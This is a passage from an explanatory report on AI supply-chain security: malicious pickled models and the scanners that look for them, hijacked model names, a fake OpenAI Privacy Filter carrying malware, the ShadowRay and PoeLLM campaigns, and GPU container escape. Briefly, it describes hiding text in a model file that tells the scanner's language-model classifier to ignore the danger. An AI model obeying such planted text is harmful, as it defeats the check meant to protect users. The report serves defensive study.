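Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner designed to avoid both missed attacks and false alarms. It lets the framework open the file as usual, which avoids the packaging problem, but intercepts the pickle before Python can run it. DITTO then goes through the pickle's instructions and records each sensitive step without executing it. After DITTO removes the routine steps, a language model classifies the rest as normal loading or an attack.

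One test covered 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, most of the malicious ones from Kellas and colleagues' set. DITTO caught all the malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones over three runs. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless models and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, counting only files it managed to scan. It failed to scan about a fifth of the full set.

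DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With the default DeepSeek model, it raised 20 false alarms, and in seven of them the final verdict contradicted the model's own written analysis. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 attacks, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no mistakes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

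An attacker could also hide text in a file that tells the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO still detected the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but they say a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### Why most flags are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a hub's 2 million models are malicious, and that a scanner catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 20,000 harmless models along with the 100 malicious ones, so only about one flagged model in 200 would be malicious. The proportion would be even lower if the scanner missed some of the malicious models.

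At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, scanning the same hub would produce about 14,000 false flags. At the 6.3% measured for ModelScan and PickleScan, it would produce about 127,000. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 24,000 false flags on the hub. ModelTracer also raised none on those models, but Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in an earlier study were harmless.

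Tests on real uploads show the same pattern. Ali and Case ran four scanners that do not load models on 10,000 models from public hubs. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious, about one in 70 of those flagged. This share is higher than in the illustration only because malicious models were 16 times as common in this sample.

JFrog reported in 2025 that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" were false alarms. This is the share of flags that were wrong, so it cannot be compared with the 1% in the illustration, which is the share of harmless models flagged. If a scanner correctly flagged all 100 malicious models in the illustration, and 96% of its flags were false, it would have wrongly flagged 2,400 models, or 0.12% of the harmless ones.

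JFrog sells a competing scanner, but independent results support its claim. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 popular files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used `getattr`.

Published false-alarm rates for the same tool vary widely because studies choose different files and count alarms differently. PickleScan flagged 6.3% of harmless models in a test by Ali and Case, 28.7% in one by Qin and colleagues, and none of 3,000 in one by Pradhan and colleagues. The last result is partly circular because Pradhan and colleagues had used Hugging Face's scan results to check that the models were harmless. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as alarms, which would explain their higher figure.

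Fickling's results differ even more, but they come from different settings. Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, reports that its machine-learning allowlist caught every malicious file in the company's own test and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues tested the default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python functions, and found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless models.

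### What scanning still achieves

Defenders can reply that a scanner doesn't need to stop every attacker to be useful, because it forces attackers to disguise their files instead of taking the easiest option, copying a well-known attack. In support of this, Pradhan and colleagues found that PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, most of which used familiar functions. Published evasion methods also become somewhat less effective as vendors respond. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, for example, describes expanding Guardian to detect attacks that work through other libraries.

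Scanners create little extra work for a determined attacker. PickleScan and ModelScan are free, so an attacker can test a file against them before publishing it. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face in 2025, and the scanners did not detect it.

Recent malicious uploads were also harder to catch than those in the older collection. Ali and Case used ModelShield to check 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, though they classed only two as real-world malware. ModelScan caught 12 of the 41, PickleScan caught 23, and ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, caught 38. The 41 include only models that ModelShield found, so they can't be used to calculate its own detection rate.

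Combining methods would catch more malicious models, since ModelShield detected five of the eight that the other scanners had found in the 10,000-model sample. It missed two that crashed before their code ran and one that read a sensitive file but did nothing further. Trial loading is fast enough for a hub to use. A single copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day, although Ali and Case limited it to files of up to 5 GB, which excludes many large language models.

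## Why public models are trusted, and how names and download counts mislead

A scanner can only check a file after someone has chosen it. Most engineers choose a model by writing one line of code that passes a name in the form owner/model to a library such as Transformers. The library finds the repository with that name on Hugging Face, downloads the latest version and loads it.

Anyone who runs that line assumes that the name still belongs to the same owner and that a model with many downloads is safe. They also assume that the hub has checked the files, that today's version is the same as yesterday's, and that a converted or fine-tuned copy is faithful to its source. These assumptions usually hold, so people stop checking them. Researchers and criminals have shown how each can fail.

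### Names that change hands

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat research team, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger can take over a model's name on Hugging Face after its owner deletes their account. The account name becomes available again, so the stranger can register it, create a model under the old model's name and upload different files. Programs that still download the model by its old name then receive the stranger's files.

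If an owner deletes their account, the model disappears and programs that download it fail until someone recreates it, which gives users a chance to notice. But some owners first transfer the model to another account, for example after a company merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

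The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms whose catalogues let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. Google's showed a green check mark beside these models, meaning Google had verified that they could run on its platform. For each catalogue, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell when the platform deployed it.

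On Google's platform, the shell gave them access to a dedicated container with limited reach into the surrounding cloud environment. On Microsoft's, they got the permissions of the endpoint that served the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the user's Azure environment. They later removed the malicious code and report no attack on real victims.

Customers of these catalogues may never visit Hugging Face and may think the model comes from Google or Microsoft. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. This does not help people who download directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names anyone could claim. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed, although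 they had discussed it with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

A project's code may still contain a model's name long after the model's owner has deleted their account. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 open-source projects that use public models. The projects changed their models in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (14%), about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing the old ones.

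### Names that look familiar

An attacker who cannot take over a trusted name can register one that resembles it. *TypoSmart* (2025) attributes such lookalikes to the permissive naming policies of public registries. On Hugging Face, an attacker can imitate the owner's name, the model's name or both.

In 2025, researchers from two Chinese universities compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, but only 10.4% of these, or about 160, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. They also found 302 lookalikes among 127,011 organisation accounts, and 4.8% of the lookalikes, about 14, showed explicit malicious intent. The problem seemed worse for datasets. They found 625 lookalikes of popular datasets, and 42.2% of a sample showed signs of deliberate impersonation.

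On a model hub, a similar name is weak evidence of an attack, because people who convert or fine-tune a model often keep its name to show where it came from. The search could also miss fakes of new models that were not yet among the 100 most downloaded. Attackers have good reason to imitate new releases, since users are looking for them and don't yet know which account is genuine.

### The fake privacy filter

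In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker then uploaded a fake version to Hugging Face from an account called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer discovered the attack on 7 May and describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The fake model's page was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

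The script first printed fake training output. A function that appeared to check the files for errors then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH files.

The attack worked only on Windows; on Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed silently. GPU clusters mostly run Linux, so the malware probably could not infect them directly. But if an engineer tried the fake on a Windows laptop, the malware could have stolen the SSH keys and login sessions that gave access to a cluster. HiddenLayer advises victims to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it, including cloud tokens.

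#### How popular it really was

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated both figures. The evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits.

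HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but they are easy to inflate because the hub counts file requests, which a program can repeat automatically. The download count is therefore not an estimate of victims. A person who downloaded the fake was safe unless they also ran its script on Windows. HiddenLayer does not say how many machines the malware infected.

The inflated figures still helped the attacker, because they put the fake at the top of the trending list, where real users could see it.

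#### What people say they look for

Few developers say that popularity decides which model they use. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Among the users, 8.3% rated likes and 13.9% rated download counts as critical to their choice, compared with 40.3% for model size and 37.5% for documentation.

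These answers may understate the effect of popularity, because rankings influence which models people find. Only about 5% of the invited users replied, so the results may not represent developers in general.

Checking the documentation would not have exposed the fake, because the attacker had copied OpenAI's. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the 1,000 most downloaded models on the hub had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Good documentation is therefore a sign of popularity, but anyone can copy it. When Ajibode and colleagues asked how people verify the model they are building on, 14.7% of users and 24% of publishers said they audit it by hand or inspect its weights. More people relied on the hub's labels and model descriptions, academic papers or the organisation's reputation.

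### What the hub has checked

Many hubs do not claim to check uploads. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared Hugging Face with Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub, and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. Even there, a "Safe" label means only that the scanners found no problem.

Hugging Face removed the fake privacy filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories containing a nearly identical malicious script. Their names referred to popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before HiddenLayer discovered the fake filter.

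Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms only an organisation's identity. An organisation gets the badge by proving it controls a web domain, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). The badge could help a user distinguish OpenAI's account from Open-OSS.

The software that loads models can also make them seem safer than they are. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library for sharing models made with the machine-learning toolkit scikit-learn. All six let a malicious model run code, even though both libraries offered loading methods described as safe. The researchers also showed that an attacker could distribute such models through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them. The flaws were disclosed with working demonstrations, and the developers have fixed them.

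Keras's "safe mode" is supposed to block hidden code, but Keras ignored the setting without warning when a user loaded a file in an older format. Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw it should fix and told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Keras's developers then fixed it in version 3.11.3. In a survey by the same researchers, users tended to trust settings that the documentation presented as secure.

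### Versions that change under the same name

A model can change even if its name and owner stay the same, because the one-line download fetches the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning each model to a commit, an identifier for one exact state of the repository. This should also protect against a stranger who takes over an abandoned name. The stranger's repository would not contain the old commit, so the program would stop with an error instead of loading the wrong model. For sensitive systems, they recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy. The system would then keep working even if the owner deleted the original.

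Pinning freezes only the files in the repository. The fake privacy filter fetched its command from another site each time the script ran, so the attacker could replace the malware even for users who had inspected and pinned the repository. HiddenLayer saw slightly different versions of one of the downloaded files over time.

### Converted and fine-tuned copies

Popular models exist in many copies that other people have converted to a new format, compressed or trained further. Users assume that a copy differs from the original only in the ways its maker describes.

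On 21 February 2024, HiddenLayer published a demonstration of an attack on the hub's safetensors conversion service that disproved this assumption. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that anyone could ask the service to convert any public model, even one that belonged to somebody else. An official account called SFconvertbot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner.

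HiddenLayer submitted a malicious model to the live service, and the model's code contacted a server that HiddenLayer controlled. The code could also have read SFconvertbot's token, which the service kept in the same environment. With that token, an attacker could have proposed altered models to any repository on the site in the name of an official service. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token.

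The service rejected a conversion if the new file's size differed from the old one's by more than 1%. This safeguard did not stop the attack because the service loaded the malicious model before comparing the sizes, and the model's code replaced the check with a harmless function. HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service on Hugging Face's platform and found that one visitor's changes persisted after the page reloaded, so an attacker could probably have tampered with every later conversion.

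Model owners had good reason to trust the official account, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. One of the Google models, used for image recognition, had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with it, and the case is a demonstration with no known victims.

An owner cannot judge a proposed change to a model by reading it, because the weights are a long list of numbers. A program can compare the weights before and after the change, and a faithful conversion to safetensors should leave them unchanged. This test does not work for a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so its users have to rely on what the maker says about the original and the extra training. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, only 31.4% of users and 27.9% of publishers traced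 a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely developers use models that carry a public security warning. They found 3,757 (22.1%) of the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged as of January 2026 in public code. These models' names appeared in 21,313 places across 5,040 GitHub repositories.

Repositories that named the models also produced 185 software packages, mostly container images. On Hugging Face, 1,239 hosted applications referred to the models, and developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models. The sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 fine-tuned versions, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

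#### What a flag and a reference mean

Scanners assign the flags automatically, and many of the flags indicate a risky format rather than planted malicious code. The most frequently referenced model in the study, which Hugging Face had made for testing software, appeared 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. The flagged models also included YOLO11, an image-recognition model that Ultralytics itself published.

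A reference doesn't show that anyone loaded the model either, since the name may appear in a list of options or in a program that nobody runs. But the search also missed private code and names that programs assemble at runtime. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a measure of potential exposure.

#### How the code loads them

The researchers then looked at what programs do with a flagged model's name. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests, and turned each file into a graph of how information moves through the program. They searched these graphs for recurring patterns around the model's name.

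In the simplest pattern, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. Other programs first store the name in a variable or pass it through their own functions. Some load the model only under certain conditions, such as when no copy is on the disk. None of the patterns included a provenance check, such as verifying a signature or comparing a hash.

This is good evidence that developers don't routinely make such checks, but a search for common patterns can miss a check that only a few projects make. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs to simplify them. A pinned commit is a text value, so the study probably cannot show how many projects pin their models.

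The researchers also found more direct evidence of risk in 553 cases where code loads a flagged model in the way its warning describes. Of these, 272 used loading functions that have no safeguard against malicious pickles, and 261 left out or disabled an available safeguard. In 48 cases, the code also turned on `trust_remote_code`.

Some of the 261 may be safer than they appear. Nguyen and colleagues count a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if it doesn't specify the `weights_only` restriction. But PyTorch has applied that restriction by default since version 2.6, so code that is risky on an older installation can be protected on a newer one.

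### The case for open models

Attackers can use open models to deceive users, but openness also lets outsiders discover the deception. HiddenLayer could analyze the fake privacy filter's script, examine the accounts that had liked the model and find related uploads because all of this was public. Most users never inspect a model's files, but they benefit when someone else does and reports a problem. Users who want more control can pin a version, keep their own copy or compare a copy with the original.

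People who use a closed model through a company's servers also have to trust that company, and they have fewer ways to check the model. They cannot examine the weights, and they depend on the company to tell them when it changes the model. They also send the company their data.

Closed models have one clear security advantage for a cluster's owner. The model runs on the provider's machines, so a malicious model file cannot run code on the owner's. But the owner still needs software to connect to the provider, and that software can carry an attack too. LiteLLM, for example, connected many of its users to closed models.

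## Ray and other cluster software that accepts commands without a login

Some cluster software runs commands for anyone who can connect to it over the network, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to install a malicious package or load a malicious model. Attacks on this software count as supply-chain attacks only in the broad sense that the companies running it took both the software and its default settings from open-source projects.

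### Why Ray runs any code it receives

Ray splits a Python program into tasks and runs them on many machines at once. The PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts the project, counts more than 237 million downloads. Anyscale, which originally developed Ray, sells a managed version.

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. To start a job, an engineer sends a short web request to the head node's Jobs API. The request contains a command, usually one that launches a Python script. Ray runs the command, and the script then requests processors, memory and GPUs on the other nodes from Ray's scheduler. The Jobs API runs alongside the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster.

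Ray can't limit jobs to a list of safe commands, because training and data processing need to run arbitrary code. According to *Security*, Ray's official guidance, Ray runs whatever it is given without distinguishing an ordinary experiment from malware. Ray's components also exchange pickled objects, which can run code when a program loads them, so blocking the Jobs API alone would not make an exposed cluster safe.

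Until November 2025, open-source Ray had no login of its own. Unlike Slurm, Ray has no separate permissions for developers who share a cluster and doesn't isolate their jobs from each other. Anyone who could reach the Jobs API therefore controlled the whole cluster.

### The first ShadowRay campaign and the dispute over the flaw

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered the problem in August 2023, and attackers were exploiting it by September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Another security company, Oligo, disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. In Oligo's later report, *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) call the attacks the first known campaign to exploit AI workloads in the wild. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and stole secrets and data from running jobs.

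The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks it "Disputed". The NVD entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, records the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation already rules out use outside a strictly controlled network. The maintainers fixed some related problems and published advice on restricting access to clusters, but they left the Jobs API open.

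Ray's developers had a reasonable argument, since Ray is meant to run submitted code and a firewall can keep strangers away from it. Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that the design is safe on a trusted network, but they object that many users put Ray on the internet anyway and that the "disputed" label makes the danger harder to manage. Security teams usually deal with a flaw by upgrading to a fixed version, but no fixed version of Ray existed, so a fully updated cluster was as open as an old one. Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits from the view that upgrades and code scans are not enough. The second campaign nevertheless supported its prediction about users.

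A closed network also gives less protection than the maintainers suggest. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, warns that every machine inside the network is in effect authorised to submit work. A malicious package on one of those machines could therefore start jobs across the cluster, even if the firewall blocked every outsider.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo found a new group attacking Ray clusters through the same interface. The group called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. Much of Oligo's evidence comes from job histories on hijacked dashboards and from the repository where the attackers kept their scripts.

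#### How the attackers got in and spread

The attackers first sent a small test job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job made any machine that ran it contact a public service that logs connections, so the attackers could see which machines would run a stranger's commands. They then submitted jobs that looked for processors, GPUs and cloud credentials. When a job failed, the attackers used the errors shown on Ray's dashboard to correct the next attempt. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the scripts because their comments were so thorough.

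The attackers spread to the other machines through the same Ray scheduler that ran the owner's programs, so they didn't need a second flaw or a stolen password. Ray lets a programmer choose which node runs a task. The attackers' script got a list of all working nodes from Ray, then submitted a copy of the malware as a task for each one. A single job could put the malware on every node of a 1,000-node cluster.

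The malware was also hard to remove. Infected machines downloaded the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes, and the attackers added their own SSH keys so they could return without using Ray. They opened reverse shells as well, and one stayed open for 22 hours. Some hijacked clusters searched for other exposed Ray servers and sent them the test job, so the campaign spread like a worm.

GitLab, which hosted the scripts, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. The attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account there within two hours.

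#### The 60% cap and the GPU mining

The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. One script counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them from Ray, which left enough for some of the owner's jobs to continue. The limit applied to the cluster as a whole, so on one large cluster, 60% of the machines ran at full load. This load would have been visible on the individual machines, but an owner who checked only the cluster's average might have missed the mining.

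The miners ran under the names of ordinary Linux services. Other scripts killed rival miners and could also kill any process that used more than a quarter of the processor. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often stopped legitimate work this way, so the attacks were not always discreet, despite the 60% cap.

The attackers especially wanted NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. On one cluster, programs were using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. Oligo concluded that a miner was running in a separate process that the dashboard didn't count. A loaded but idle model could produce the same readings, but Oligo's conclusion is more convincing because the attackers later installed Rigel, a GPU mining program.

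One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Oligo does not estimate the attackers' income, but their mining account reached first place among more than 100 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

#### The data, models and credentials

The clearest theft was of MySQL passwords, which the attackers found in job settings and configuration files. The passwords gave full control of a live application's database. Oligo also saw cloud credentials and security tokens on the compromised machines. One server was connected to a network drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Oligo wrote in a caption that the archive would expand to petabytes, but this is probably a mistake, because it would require compression of more than 4,000 to one.

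The evidence that the attackers took any models is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo write that the attackers "could steal" models, source code and user data from the machines. Wiz's summary of the campaign changes this to a claim that they did, but Oligo's account supports only the claim that they could reach these files.

The group also used the clusters to flood websites with connections and knock them offline. Some of the targets may have been rival mining pools.

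### How many Ray servers were exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at a few thousand during the first campaign. For November 2025 they give both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000", which are close enough to have come from similar searches on different days. The size of the increase is less clear, because a chart caption in the same report describes the rise to 200,000 as tenfold, which implies a starting point of about 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

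The charts use data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Shodan can find machines that appear to run a Ray dashboard, but some are honeypots, which researchers set up to attract and record attacks. Oligo doesn't estimate how many are honeypots. Researchers had more reason to run them after the first campaign became public, so honeypots may account for part of the increase.

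An exposed server hasn't necessarily been broken into, either. Oligo confirmed that only "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and it gives no total for the second campaign's victims. For the first campaign, Oligo uses "thousands" for both the exposed servers and the compromised ones. If both counts are right, the attackers may have compromised a large share of the exposed servers. The counts can also understate the damage, because one dashboard may control a thousand machines.

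### The login Ray has added

Three days after Oligo's report, Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that open-source Ray had not enforced any authentication for its dashboard or interfaces. Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced a token, a shared secret that every node and every user's program must present. Users had to turn the token on themselves, although Saglam's announcement called it "opt-out", which would mean that it was on unless they disabled it. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, listed the off-by-default setting as a new flaw with a severity of 9.3.

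The same version fixed a flaw that let attackers reach Ray through a developer's web browser. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where outsiders can't connect to it directly. To keep websites from sending it commands, Ray rejected requests labeled as coming from a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that label. The attacker also had to get around the browser's rule against one site reading or controlling another, and could do so with DNS rebinding. In this technique, the attacker's web address first leads to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so the page can submit a job to the local copy of Ray. The developer only had to visit a malicious page or load a malicious advertisement.

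On 17 August 2026, CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Federal agencies had three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The listing is evidence of attacks, but it doesn't include the number of victims. The flaw weakens the closed-network argument because a developer could keep Ray off the internet, as advised, and still lose control of it.

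Ray's authentication tokens were still optional that August, but its documentation describes a two-step change to the default. Version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters. If an engineer manually starts a head node without a token, it still runs, but with a warning. From version 2.61, the default applies to every cluster, and Ray refuses to start a manually launched head node without a token unless the engineer explicitly disables authentication.

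A token would have blocked the ShadowRay attackers' first request, since they had only the cluster's address. It gives less protection against an intruder already on a developer's machine, because Ray stores the token there as plain text. The token never expires, everyone who holds it has the same access to the cluster, and it can travel unencrypted over the network. Ray's maintainers therefore still tell users to keep clusters on a closed network. Clusters running older versions stay open until someone upgrades them.

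### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

In November 2025, Oligo also described a flaw shared by several inference servers, which run trained models and answer requests. Large models often need several processes or machines, and many servers pass messages between them through ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. Its Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. An attacker who can send a message to a program that uses this function can run code there.

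Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that can't carry instructions. Oligo then found the same pattern, which it called ShadowMQ, in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference servers, and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve.

Some of the projects had copied the vulnerable code from each other. SGLang's developers noted in the affected file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects. Developers often reuse open-source code this way to save work, but a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies. Security tools that check installed packages for known flaws can also miss the copies, because SGLang can contain vLLM code without vLLM being installed.

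NVIDIA and Modular fixed the flaw in their software, and vLLM's developers switched the default to a newer engine that doesn't have it. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only a partial fix and Sarathi-Serve had none.

ShadowMQ was a set of disclosed flaws with no known victims, and an outsider could not always exploit them directly. In vLLM, the flaw affected multi-machine clusters running the older engine, and an attacker generally had to control the main machine first to take over the others. NVIDIA said the flaw in its software required local access. For many clusters, the main danger was therefore lateral movement after a break-in.

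### Attacks on gateways and workflow tools in 2026

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three real break-ins to AI systems that their owners had exposed to the internet. In each case, the attackers wanted credentials, computing power or both.

The first victim ran a LiteLLM gateway, which can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A flaw in LiteLLM's function for testing these connections let a logged-in user run commands on the server. A second flaw, in the web framework Starlette, could let an outsider bypass the login, so together the two allowed remote code execution without a key. Microsoft is highly confident that the attacker came in through the exposed gateway, and found the evidence consistent with the use of both flaws.

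The attacker first read the gateway's master key, the model providers' keys and the database connection details from the running process. They used the connection details to copy more keys from the gateway's database, including ones it had issued to the company's users. They also added an SSH key for later access and prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining.

According to the security company Brandefense, the command flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. A company that responded to the malicious March releases by pinning the last clean version before them would therefore still have had the flaw.

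The second victim used RAGFlow, which helps language models answer questions from a company's documents. The attacker added hidden code that captured each provider key when someone entered it in the settings. If the company had replaced a stolen key without finding this code, the attacker would have received the new key too. Microsoft is highly confident that the attacker got in through the exposed application, but could not determine which flaw they used.

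The third case involved Kestra, a tool that runs automated workflows. Microsoft is highly confident that the attacker exploited a flaw in Kestra's login, then created a workflow that ran shell commands. Workflow tools normally run commands, as Ray does. The attacker used the commands to read secrets from other containers' settings and install a miner.

These cases show how such attacks work but not how common they are, and Microsoft sells a product that detects them. They were probably not isolated, however. In a June case reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the security company Darktrace found a miner on a LiteLLM server that had access to AI models in its owner's AWS account. In early September, CISA added seven flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, including ones in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI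 Infrastructure* (2026).

Honeypots also attracted sustained attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 90-day experiment in which Wiz recorded attempts to run commands and mine cryptocurrency on decoys that imitated LiteLLM and other AI services. *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments* counts about 33,000 LiteLLM installations on the internet, roughly 11 times as many as Shriki examined. As with Ray, this count doesn't measure how many were vulnerable.

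### The PoeLLM botnet

The largest documented campaign of 2026 against exposed AI servers began in April. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, found malware on more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of the victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, a program for running models locally. Hundreds of others ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which hosts source code.

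The researchers discovered the campaign in June through a hijacked Ivanti Sentry server, a mobile device gateway that is not specific to AI. The attacker was evidently looking for any exposed server with a known flaw, and many of those servers ran AI software.

From May, the attacker mostly scanned for the standard network ports of Gotenberg and LiteLLM. When the scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent it a request that made it download the malware. In the sample Black Lotus Labs analysed, the request to LiteLLM went to the same MCP test function that Microsoft had linked to its gateway case. A fix had been available since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, so prompt updates would probably have closed this route before the main scanning began.

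The malware's name, PoeLLM, comes from the way it finds its control server. It reads a poem on GitHub, takes four words from fixed places and uses a built-in dictionary to turn each one into a number. The four numbers form the server's IP address. The attacker can move to a new server by changing the four words, without touching the infected machines. Lumen engineer Ryan English explains in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) that someone who finds the poem sees no link, file or encrypted text that might look suspicious.

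Infected servers mine cryptocurrency, scan for new victims and attack them, so blocking one server does little to stop the others. English calls the botnet "a private army of AI-enabled proxies" and warns that the attacker could steal credentials or use the victims' models. Both would be possible because the malware can run further commands. But when Kapko interviewed English in October, the researchers had confirmed only mining and attacks on other servers, and were still investigating what else the attacker had done.

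## How GPU containers fail to hold an intruder

An intruder who gets in through a malicious package, a model file or an exposed server often ends up inside a container, which should isolate them from the host machine and its other jobs. This isolation is weaker on GPU machines because a container needs the host's help to reach the GPU.

### What a GPU container shares with its host

Programs in a container are ordinary Linux processes with their own files, process list and network connections, and limits on memory and processor time. But they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host, so a program that can reach a kernel flaw may be able to take over the machine.

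GPU jobs give a container more contact with the host. They need device files, which programs use to communicate with hardware. These files connect the job to NVIDIA's driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. GPU jobs also need NVIDIA libraries that match the host's driver, so the host normally supplies them when the container starts.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an open-source set of tools, makes these connections. On Kubernetes clusters, administrators often install it through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages the GPU software on each machine. Wiz describes how a container starts with the toolkit on Docker, a common program for running containers:

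1. The toolkit adds an extra step, called a hook, to Docker's instructions for creating the container.
2. A lower-level program lays out the image's files and begins to isolate the container.
3. The hook runs on the host with high privileges and places the GPU devices and libraries in the container.
4. The remaining restrictions take effect, and the user's program starts.

The weak point is step 3, where a privileged program on the host works among files that the image's builder chose, before all the restrictions are in place. A malicious image can therefore attack the host before any program inside the container starts.

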